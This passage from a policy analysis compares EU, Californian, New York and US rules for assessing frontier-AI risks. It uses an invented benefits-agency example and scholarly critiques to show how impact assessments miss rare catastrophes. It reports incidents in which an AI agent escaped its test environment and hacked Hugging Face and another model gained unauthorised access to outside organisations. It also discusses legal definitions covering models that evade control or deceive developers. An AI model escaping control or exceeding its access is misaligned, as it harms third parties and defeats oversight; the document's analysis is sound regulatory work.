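| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its escape | 5 days |
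| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These deadlines apply even to an incident that causes a single death, which is far smaller than the scenarios in the rest of the chapter.

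### Who signed, and what the AI Office has enforced

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but it still has to comply with Article 55 for any model that meets the definition.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

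The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered safety, cybersecurity and copyright. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, counts more than 30 recipients but dates the requests to 1 September. The August date is probably right, because Mätzler's firm represents model providers.

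Two incidents from the summer then drew more attention. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Office had sent both companies information requests about the incidents. The Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report.

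*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these events. The Act's text offers some support for both sides. Its duties fall on providers that put a model on the EU market, so they may not apply to a company testing a model it has not released. But Article 55 also covers risks from a model's development.

The Commission has since asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. As of early December, the AI Office had not announced any fine or recall.

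### Fundamental rights in the Code

None of the four specified risks is a fundamental-rights risk such as discrimination or loss of privacy. The third draft, in March 2025, moved several such risks to a list that companies could choose to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that this made assessing risks to rights and democracy voluntary.

The final Code partly reversed the change. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that signatories must draw up their list of possible risks from the types in Appendix 1.1, which include risks to fundamental rights and societal well-being. The appendix gives non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and democratic processes as examples. Signatories have to look for these risks, but they assess them fully only if they conclude the risks are systemic.

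Suppose the company that trained the language model in the hiring tool finds that the model marks down people with career breaks. This bias could affect millions of applicants through many products. But the company can argue that older and weaker models have the same bias, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. If the AI Office accepts this, the company can stop assessing that risk. It can't use the same argument to stop assessing the risk of cyberattacks, because the Code specifies that risk.

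The company's model report must still describe how it searched for risks, so the AI Office can see and challenge the reasoning. The Code also addresses rights in its treatment of manipulation, which it links to harm to democratic processes and fundamental rights, and in its 15-day rule for incidents. None of this gives job applicants a way to object, since they do not receive the model report.

The drafters' main reason for not listing every serious harm from AI was legal. The chairs of the drafting groups say in their statement that the core of the Act's definition is a risk's link to the most advanced capabilities. They also cite difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. They wrote the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. A full list would have duplicated other laws and taken testers' time away from dangers that only these companies can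 examine.

This helps explain why the list is short, but it is a weaker justification for what the list leaves out. Hacker and colleagues identify discrimination at scale as a systemic risk that the Act overlooks, and their argument applies to the Act's definition as much as to the Code. The hiring tool's provider has to address bias under Article 9, and a public employer has to consider it in a FRIA, but each would examine only one product. Only the model's developer can test the shared source of the bias, and it also has the best argument for leaving bias out of its assessment.

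### California's SB 53

California's law has applied since January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state statute specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI. AGORA, a database of AI laws, includes the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

#### What counts as catastrophic

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

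- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The numbers make the definition clearer than the EU's, but the definition excludes a lot. If criminals used a model to commit 1,000 separate frauds costing $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single incident would come close to the minimum. Manipulating an election is not on the list, and a fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage.

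The definition also excludes risks from information that is available elsewhere in a substantially similar form, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to. These exceptions keep developers from being held responsible for facts found in any library. They are harder to apply to a model that gathers a hundred public facts and explains how to combine them, because a court could treat the combination as new information or as just a more convenient form of what was already public.

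The act sets no minimum probability for a "material" risk, so developers have to decide which unlikely risks count. A 1-in-10,000 chance of 5,000 deaths, for example, has an expected loss of only half a life, but its severity is far above the act's minimum, which is a reason to include it.

#### Who has to do what

A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue.

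Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. With each new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They can remove trade secrets and security details if they explain the redactions. Smaller frontier developers publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses.

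The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds, applies safeguards and uses outside assessors. The act does not set the thresholds or require a particular test. Unlike the Code, it does not require a model's risks to be acceptable before the company releases it. A company that published a weak framework and followed it could comply.

#### Internal use

A model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it, especially if it writes the company's code or helps train its successor. Large developers must therefore assess catastrophic risks from their own use of frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

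This is one of the act's strongest features because it does not depend on a model's release. Lawyers are still arguing over whether the EU's AI Act applied to agents that escaped during testing.

#### Incidents and penalties

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The narrow definition covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury after someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or after a loss of control. It also covers a model deceiving its developer, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

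A large developer that breaks the rules, including its own framework, can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can bring the case.

The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the computing threshold. The argument for these changes is that smaller firms could not afford the paperwork and that the market for auditors is new. But without audits, the public must rely mainly on the companies' own summaries and on staff who report problems.

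### New York's RAISE Act as amended

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than California's. It prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to replace much of the text. The amendments, which became law in March 2026, removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53. The New York act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

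| | EU: AI Act and Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10^25, which the provider can contest | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Revenue condition | None | More than $500 million for most duties | More than $500 million for most duties |
| Minimum harm | None | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Same as California |
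| Rule on release | Only if the signatory finds the risks acceptable | Follow the published framework | Follow the published framework |
| Internal use | Part of the model report | Confidential summaries to the state | Confidential summaries to the state |
| First incident report | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

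New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services that oversees developers and can make rules and publish annual reports. The office could matter more than the shorter deadline because it is permanent, so its staff can learn to recognise a poor assessment.

The fines are small relative to a large developer's revenue. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million under the AI Act and up to $1 million per violation in California. Legal costs and damage to its reputation might deter it more than the fines.

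### Voluntary federal arrangements

The US has no federal statute that requires these assessments. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) therefore calls the arrangement licensing in practice. On 29 September, companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed under the accord to set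 up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord could bring back the outside audits that California dropped, but no statute would require them.

### Do the computing thresholds still work?

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed figures that undermine the American threshold. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the initial run. SB 53 counts those too, so the company's figure and the legal threshold are roughly comparable.

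Under SB 53, a model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is. Its developer doesn't have to cover it in the framework or publish a risk assessment for it. The act encourages developers to report incidents that involve such a model but doesn't require them to.

Anthropic is probably still covered by the act. A company is a frontier developer if even one of its models exceeds the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, notes that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models exceeding it. The duties would then apply only to those models. A rival that stayed below 10^26 would have no duties, even if it had billions in revenue and an equally capable model.

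The practical effect is limited for now because the leading companies publish assessments voluntarily, and many have signed the EU's Code. But SB 53 was supposed to make these practices compulsory, and a company could still stop publishing assessments for a model below the threshold without breaking the act.

Better training methods will widen the gap. If the computing power needed for the same abilities fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three. An equally capable model would fall below the American threshold immediately and below the EU's in the third year.

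Anthropic has recommended a training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOPs since June 2026. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A lower threshold might not have been enough, because SB 53 requires a report only if there is death or injury, catastrophic harm or a dangerous form of deception, and a hack of another company's servers may involve none of these.

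In the EU, the Code's drafters worry instead that the threshold will cover too many models. They had a handful of companies in mind, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. California could lower its threshold with less of this problem, because its $500 million revenue condition would still exempt small developers from most duties.

The EU can also correct its threshold more easily than California can. The Commission can change the figure, cover a capable model that falls below it or exempt a harmless one above it. An early version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust who was covered, but legislators removed that power. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

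Every computing threshold also depends on information that developers usually keep secret. Uuk summarises an open letter calling on the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about computing power and test results. Without such checks, a regulator may not learn that a model was below the threshold unless its developer chooses to disclose it, as Anthropic did.

Other measures also have problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it as a limit, partly because it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what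 they can do. Direct tests of dangerous abilities are more closely tied to the harm, but a developer can run them only once it has a model. Legislators chose computing as the measure because a developer can plan its computing budget in advance.

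## One AI system taken through each assessment

An AI system can fall under several of these laws at once, and the organisations that assess it may never see each other's work. The following example and all its figures are invented.

In 2028, a benefits agency in an EU country receives 100,000 claims a year for disability and housing benefits. It starts using an AI assistant that reads each claim with its attachments and recommends whether to grant it, and a caseworker makes the final decision. To save staff time, the agency also lets the assistant correct records in other government databases, including the population register. A software firm built the assistant on a highly capable language model from a Californian developer. The developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and its model and revenue are above the thresholds in California's SB 53.

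Two things can go wrong:

- Wrongful refusals. In 2% of claims, the assistant wrongly recommends a refusal and the caseworker accepts it. This happens to 2,000 people a year.
- A mass register error. One winter night, the assistant marks several hundred thousand living people as dead in the population register. Pharmacies and heating programmes that rely on the register turn them away, and 1,000 people die before staff can restore the records. The chance of this is 1 in 100,000 per year.

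The table also covers a Canadian federal department that uses the same assistant.

| Assessment | Who completes it | What they can know | Harms they would look for | Result that forces a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPIA | The agency, with advice from its data protection officer | Its own claims, staff and database permissions; the model only through suppliers' documents | Harm to people in the databases, whether from the design or from faults and attacks | A risk that stays high: the agency must drop the plan or consult the regulator |
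| FRIA | The agency | The same, plus the software firm's information about the system | Harm likely to affect particular groups, including people whose data the agency does not hold | None: the agency notifies the authority and can go ahead |
| Canada's questionnaire | The department | Much the same as the agency | Effects on rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems | Level III or IV: a human must make the final decision, and a senior official or the Treasury Board must approve the system |
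| EU Code of Practice | The developer, with outside evaluators for some tests | The model's training and abilities; little about the agency | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation and other systemic risks | An unacceptable risk: the developer must add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model |
| SB 53 | The developer | The same as under the Code | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one of three specified ways | Whatever the developer's own framework prescribes |

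### What the agency would find

The agency's DPIA could cover both harms. The EDPB's template requires the controller to identify at least the threats that could lead to illegitimate access to data, its undesired modification or its disappearance. A mass register error is an undesired modification, and the people who die are data subjects. An assessor who goes through the connected databases one by one should therefore think of such an error.

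The agency can study refusals by running the assistant on 1,000 old claims that experienced caseworkers have checked, and it should see about 20 wrongful refusals. The same test is useless for the register error. A yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, spread over 100,000 claims, is 1 in 10 billion per claim, so the agency would almost certainly not see the error even in a million claims. The suppliers' documents may not help either, because they might not cover how the model reacts to instructions that a fraudster has hidden in a medical letter, or whether next month's version will behave the same way.

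In the FRIA, the agency can reuse parts of its DPIA and add other affected groups, such as the children of people who lose a benefit. But Article 27 refers to risks "likely" to have an impact on these groups, so on a literal reading the agency can leave out the register error. The agency then describes how caseworkers check the recommendations and how claimants can complain, submits the form and starts using the assistant. If it connects the assistant to the population register a year later, it has to update the FRIA only if it considers the old information out of date.

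### What the Canadian score would show

The Canadian directive clearly covers the assistant's recommendations. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives assessing benefit applications as an example of an administrative decision.

Suppose the assistant scores 114 of the 169 risk points, or 67%, including 32 of the 52 points in the impact area. That puts it in Level III. If the department earns the 15% deduction for its safeguards, the score falls to 57%, which is still Level III. This level requires a human to make the final decision, which caseworkers already do, so the main changes are an expert review and approval by the department's top official. A real federal system for managing a claims workload had a raw score of 30, which put it in Level I, and needed no expert review, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact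 Assessment Results*.

The mass register error might not change the level. If the department gave the worst possible answer to every impact question, the score would rise by 20 points to 134, or 79%, which is Level IV. The deduction would lower it to 67%, back to Level III. The department might also leave the register out of its answers, because correcting a record is not a decision about a claim.

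Canadian officials may be able to examine the assistant more closely than the EU agency can. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive requires a department that uses proprietary software to keep the right to access and test the system and to authorise outside reviewers. The department must also obtain every released version of the proprietary components. That would be hard if the language model counts as a component, because a developer that runs its model only on its own servers is unlikely to hand over a copy.

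### What the developer would find

Several people at the developer share the work, and none of them needs to know about the benefits agency. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that under the Code, the company must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Roughly, this separates the people who manage a risk from those who check their work. The company must also give everyone with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

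Their tests are only partly relevant to the register error. If the model ignored limits its users had set, the developer would have to treat this as a possible loss of control. If the model instead misread an instruction and changed 300,000 records the agency had allowed it to change, the failure would look more like an ordinary software fault. The 1,000 deaths are far above SB 53's minimum, but an accidental database change probably fits none of the act's three types of catastrophic risk.

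Both kinds of assessment can therefore miss the register error. The agency knows that the model is connected to the register but cannot study the model closely. The developer could do so, but it doesn't know about the connection. A careful developer could still write a general scenario about models with access to government records. The software firm is better placed to catch the error, since it deals with both organisations and has to manage foreseeable risks to health under Article 9 of the AI Act, but it might not consider this risk foreseeable.

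### How the catastrophe drops out

Suppose the agency has thought of both harms and knows their probabilities. It rates each harm's likelihood and severity from 1 to 4, multiplies the two ratings, and accepts any risk that scores below 6. It also calculates the expected harm, pricing a wrongful refusal at €1,000 and a death at €5 million.

| | Wrongful refusals | Mass register error |
|---|---|---|
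| Likelihood in a year | 4 (highly probable) | 1 (improbable) |
| Severity | 3 (serious) | 4 (very serious or irreversible) |
| Score | 12 | 4 |
| Expected harm in a year | 2,000 refusals | 0.01 deaths |
| Expected cost in a year | €2 million | €50,000 |

The register error scores 4, so the agency accepts it and does nothing more. An equally unlikely error that killed only one person would get the same score.

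Expected harm takes the number of deaths into account, but it makes the register error look even less important. The expected harm from the wrongful refusals is 40 times as large. The exact values assigned to a death and a refusal hardly matter, since the refusals come out worse unless one death counts as much as 200,000 wrongful refusals. Gasiola and colleagues call this the "blind spot" of expected risk, because a harm of extreme severity and low probability can end up in the lowest category.

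The ranking is defensible, and an agency with one small team of engineers should probably fix the refusals first. But the ranking doesn't justify ignoring the register error. If a limit of 100 register changes an hour cost €10,000 a year and removed nearly all of the €50,000 expected loss, the reduction in expected harm alone would justify it. An agency that stops at the cut-off score never compares these figures.

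The agency can avoid this result under existing guidance by relying on the EDPB's footnote about extreme severity or by using Mantelero's tables of levels. With the tables, the result depends on how they treat an improbable but very severe harm.

### From one deployer to 500

Now suppose 500 organisations use systems built on the same model. Each correctly estimates that it faces a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of a disaster that kills 1,000 people. If the disasters are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − 0.99999^500, or about 0.5%. Over ten years, it is nearly 5%.

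This also changes which safeguards are worth paying for. The 500 organisations together face five expected deaths a year, or €25 million at the agency's price per death. A repair to the shared model that cost €1 million a year would be well worth it for the group, but no single deployer would pay that much to avoid its own expected loss of €50,000.

The disasters may not be independent, because all 500 systems contain the same model. An update could introduce a fault that makes every copy corrupt records on the same night. In the extreme case, the fault strikes either everyone or no one:

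| | Independent disasters | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| What each deployer sees | A 1-in-100,000 chance of 1,000 deaths | A 1-in-100,000 chance of 1,000 deaths |
| Chance of any disaster in a year | About 1 in 200 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Deaths if it happens | Almost always 1,000 | 500,000 |
| Expected deaths in a year | 5 | 5 |

Neither the deployers' assessments nor the expected number of deaths would show the difference. But 500,000 deaths at once could be much worse for a society than the same number spread over a very long time, because the hospitals and agencies that would normally help could all be dealing with the same failure. Real cases probably fall between these extremes, because organisations give their assistants different permissions and a fault that spreads over several days leaves time to warn others.

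The EDPB's template has no field for other organisations that use the same model, and Article 27 does not mention them either. The FRIA rules could make deployers' mistakes more alike, because they allow a deployer to rely on the provider's assessment in similar cases. If the provider overlooked the register error, every agency that relies on its assessment may overlook it too. The model's developer at least knows its direct customers, and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers harm that spreads through products built on a model.

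### When nobody knows the probability

The agency could not actually know that the probability is 1 in 100,000, because in this example no assistant has ever caused a mass register error. Gasiola and colleagues give the creation of a bioweapon with an AI system as an example of an event too rare or too new for anyone to measure its probability.

An assessor who relies only on observed frequencies would put the probability of such an event at zero, and therefore its expected harm at zero too. Gasiola and colleagues point out that this gives companies a reason to collect little data. A Bayesian assessor avoids the zero by starting from a prior estimate and updating it with evidence. But when there is almost no evidence, the result depends mostly on the prior estimate.

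Suppose experts' estimates for the register error range from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000 per year. Its expected cost is then between €500 and €5 million a year. At the low end, the wrongful refusals cost 4,000 times as much as the register error, and at the high end the register error costs two and a half times as much as the refusals. Which of the two ranks higher on expected harm therefore depends on the probability someone chooses.

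Experience would narrow this range very slowly. Ten years without a disaster would give the 500 deployers 5,000 years of combined evidence. Even if the true probability were 0.06% a year for each deployer, 60 times the assumed figure, there would still be a 5% chance of no disasters in that time. To rule out anything above 1 in 100,000 a year by the same standard, the group would need about 600 years without a disaster. If the danger is a shared fault, ten years of use by 500 deployers count as only ten observations, which would be compatible with a yearly probability as high as 26%.

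Gasiola and colleagues recommend estimating probability under several interpretations of the concept. A cautious assessor could use the upper end of the resulting range. If the agency applied their severity-first approach to its own list of harms, it would estimate probabilities only for harms above a severity threshold. It would then have to investigate the register error before it could dismiss it as very improbable.

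### Which refusals the developer would miss

The developer's assessment has the opposite weakness. Suppose the agency investigates its 2,000 wrongful refusals and finds these causes:

| Cause | Refusals | Could the developer have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant treats gaps in a work history as disqualifying, although national law makes an exception for carers | 1,200 | No, because it does not know the benefit rules or the software firm's instructions to the model |
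| The agency's scanner garbles handwritten dates | 500 | No, because the fault is outside the model |
| The model misunderstands people who write in a second language | 300 | Yes, if it tested for this |

SB 53 would not cover these refusals, even if 500 agencies each made 2,000 of them a year, because lost benefits are not property damage and separate refusals are not a single incident.

The developer might discover the problem with second-language writers when it searches for risks under the Code. As with the bias in the hiring tool, it could then argue that weaker models make the same mistakes, and stop assessing the problem.

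Even a test on realistic claims could mislead the developer, because a wrongful refusal rate of 2% may sound low. If only 3,000 of the 100,000 claims come from carers, the mistake about work histories causes 40% of their claims to be wrongly refused. To discover this, an assessor has to know about the exception and compare the results for carers with those for everyone else. The agency can do that in its DPIA or FRIA. Canada's questionnaire also covers how well a system performs for clients with different personal characteristics, although a department might not think of carers as a group.

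The developer also cannot see how caseworkers use the recommendations. In this example, they approved all 2,000 wrongful refusals. If the agency expects each caseworker to close 60 claims in an eight-hour day, each has eight minutes per claim and a strong incentive to accept the assistant's advice. The agency could record this problem under human oversight in its FRIA and lower the target.

The developer might still learn about the refusals after they happen, and the Code's 15-day reporting rule could then apply. But the agency would first have to notice the pattern and tell the developer, and a carer who does not appeal gives the agency no sign that anything went wrong.

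## Arguments over extending impact assessment to unlikely catastrophes

The benefits agency in the invented example might have investigated the register error if the law had required it to look for unlikely disasters. One remedy would be to add this requirement to the assessments deployers already carry out. Legal scholars, mostly writing about discrimination and privacy, have raised several doubts about what impact assessments can achieve, and their arguments apply here too. US environmental rules provide a precedent for the requirement. From 1979 to 1986, they required federal agencies to analyse the worst case when they lacked important information.

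### Harm to society

Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, separates harm to society from harm to individuals and groups. If the police use a facial recognition system that often misidentifies people of colour, each person they wrongly stop suffers individual harm, and together these people suffer collective harm. Societal harm is a setback to an interest that everyone shares, including people the system never scans, and adding up the individual harms does not capture it. In this case, the shared interest is in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

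Laws that rely on individuals to sue tend to miss societal harm. People may not know that an AI system affected them, or the harm to each of them may be too small to justify a lawsuit. Some will have consented to a practice that harms others because they get a useful service in return. Smuha adds that societal harm often appears much later and results from the combined actions of many organisations, none of which feels responsible.

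An impact assessment partly avoids these problems, since an organisation must carry it out whether or not anybody complains. But a DPIA still focuses on harm to individual data subjects. Smuha therefore proposes borrowing from environmental law. A public body that wanted to use AI in its decisions would first assess the effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, publish the result and invite comments from anyone. A public agency would monitor the effects over time, and people could challenge a decision in court without proving that it had harmed them personally.

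Smuha concedes that damage to the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill, and does not examine where the environmental mechanisms fall short. Smuha's examples are mostly of gradual harm, such as manipulative adverts that each do little but may distort an election when there are millions of them. The register error is a single event, but its victims are identifiable and their families could sue. The argument is therefore much stronger for systemic consequences than for sudden catastrophes. The same is true of *Collective Societal Risks*, in which Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, finds that the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems fall outside EU rules.

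### Measures that stand in for harm

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021) that an "impact" is a measurement that stands in for harm. For example, an assessor studying a proposed factory estimates how much more polluted a river would be if it were built. The harm that matters may be a child's illness, which the assessor does not measure. These measurements are useful because chemists, doctors and officials can all discuss them, but assessors can overlook the harm they represent.

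One of their cases is a Pennsylvania child welfare agency that used software to help decide which reports of abuse to investigate. The software predicted whether someone would report the child again and whether officials would place the child in foster care. Neither outcome is the same as abuse, but the agency had data on both.

Their other case involves an actual catastrophe. In 2018, Facebook and a consulting firm assessed the company's effects on human rights in Myanmar. About 650,000 Rohingya refugees had fled the country for Bangladesh, and the UN's human rights chief strongly suspected acts of genocide. The consultants listed effects on rights such as security, privacy and free expression. According to Metcalf and colleagues, they did not mention the refugee crisis and used the word "genocide" only twice. Low probability cannot explain the omission, because the disaster had already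 happened. The consultants categorized effects by abstract rights, which left out what had happened to the refugees. This is only one voluntary assessment, though, and it contributed to Facebook's removal of accounts linked to the Myanmar military.

Assessors also have no independent way to tell when they have finished. An assessment is good if it finds the possible harms, but assessors learn what those harms are by doing the assessment. Metcalf and colleagues call this the "assessor's regress". They would resolve it by having technical experts, other specialists and affected communities agree on what to measure, overseen by a body with the power to demand changes.

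Consulting affected people works better for hiring tools than for unprecedented disasters. Rejected applicants can describe what happened to them, but nobody has lived through a pandemic that someone started with AI, and such a pandemic would affect everyone. The best substitutes are probably people who have dealt with comparable events, such as epidemiologists and grid engineers.

The criticism also applies to catastrophic-risk assessment. Developers use a model's score on a virology test as a proxy for deaths that may never occur, and they choose tests partly because those tests are feasible to run.

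### Assessment as paperwork

*An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) gives these assessments two goals. One is to make the people who build a system think about its effects while it is still easy to change. The other is to document their decisions so that the public and policymakers can learn from them.

The firms that build AI systems have to assess them, because they have the information and expertise. Selbst expects firms to fit the task to their own priorities. He therefore expects the first goal of impact assessment, getting firms to consider and reduce social harms early, to be met only in organisations that feel a social obligation and want to do more than comply. The second goal, documenting firms' decisions to inform future policy, can make the requirement worthwhile whatever a firm's motives are.

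According to Metcalf and colleagues, the decline can happen when a law is vague and a company judges its own work, because the company gradually defines what compliance means and the assessment can become a box-ticking exercise. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University similarly predicts that AI risk management will produce technical routines that suit large companies without reducing harm enough.

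A question about catastrophe would probably become a formality sooner than the rest of the form. An employer that ignores bias may at least receive complaints, whereas a wrong answer about catastrophe would look right for as long as no disaster occurred. If 10,000 deployers had to state each year whether their system could contribute to a disaster, nearly all of them would correctly answer no, and the few with a dangerous system could copy the same sentence.

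Selbst's second goal suggests that it would be better to ask deployers for facts than for predictions: which model they use, which databases or machines it can change, and how long it would take to reverse a mistake. By comparing the answers, a regulator might discover that 500 public bodies had given the same model access to their records, which no single deployer could know. But the regulator would have to collect the forms, and most organisations never share the DPIAs they write.

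### Harm treated as risk

Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, questions whether AI's harms should be treated as risks. Risk analysis looks at whole populations, so it can hide effects on people who differ from the average, and it works best on what people can count. Those who use it also tend to assume that a technology will go into use once its problems are fixed, and neglect the option of not using it. Unlike a successful lawsuit, it usually doesn't compensate the people who get hurt.

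Experts can also present political choices as technical ones. When US regulators decided how much of a carcinogen to allow in food, they used a factor of 100 to convert the results of animal studies to humans. Choosing that number was a policy decision about how much caution to apply, though it looked scientific. A company that sets a "tolerable" probability of catastrophe makes the same kind of decision with much more at stake.

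In Kaminski's view, risk regulation is arguably well suited to taking precautions against catastrophes, but nobody can identify every danger in advance, especially in complex systems, where many tiny events coexist with a few enormous ones. If events ten times as large happened a third as often, the largest would account for most of the expected harm, and years of minor incidents might reveal little about them. Kaminski quotes the legal scholar Daniel Farber's warning that ignoring harms one cannot quantify "is literally a recipe for disaster".

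Assessment should therefore not be the only defence. Kaminski finds that AI laws underuse measures such as kill switches, emergency training and fixed points at which an operator must shut a system down. These can work even if nobody predicted the failure. The limit of 100 register changes an hour is one such measure. It contains the damage whether the cause is a software fault, a fraudster or a bad update. Governments can also start from a ban and require a company to prove safety first, as the United States does with medicines and nuclear reactors.

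In Kaminski's account of the origins of impact assessments, environmental assessments exist largely to inform the public, while many corporate ones exist to help managers. This raises another difficulty, because managers may write less candidly if they have to publish. Catastrophic risks add a second reason for secrecy, since a detailed description of how to misuse a model might help someone do it.

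### The reply that assessments can be widened

None of these criticisms shows that an impact assessment must leave out catastrophes. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) argues for regulating AI as a technology, as well as its particular applications. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024) argues that regulators should prepare for extreme events that are hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. Companies do not bear the cost of harm that spreads across society, so they have little reason to prevent it on their own.

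Hacker and colleagues propose broader systemic-risk assessments that explicitly include collective harms. They draw four dimensions from research on finance, nuclear safety and complex systems: the scale of the harm, whether it exceeds the sum of individual losses, whether it is irreversible, and whether it can cascade in ways nobody can fully predict. An assessor could turn these into questions. The benefits agency could say how many records its assistant can change and how long restoring them would take, but a regulator or the model's developer would have to say whether other agencies would fail on the same night.

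Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, objects that risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody could have foreseen. On this view, some harm is inevitable while society learns how to use AI, and rules for specific uses work better than general ones. The objection also applies to Kolt, because an assessor cannot record an event that nobody has imagined.

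This argument is weaker than it seems, because many of the disasters people fear are familiar kinds of events and only their probability is unknown. The agency does not need foresight to notice that its assistant can mark a living person as dead. A form can prompt it to consider that possibility, though no form will cover every surprise.

### Crowding out present harms

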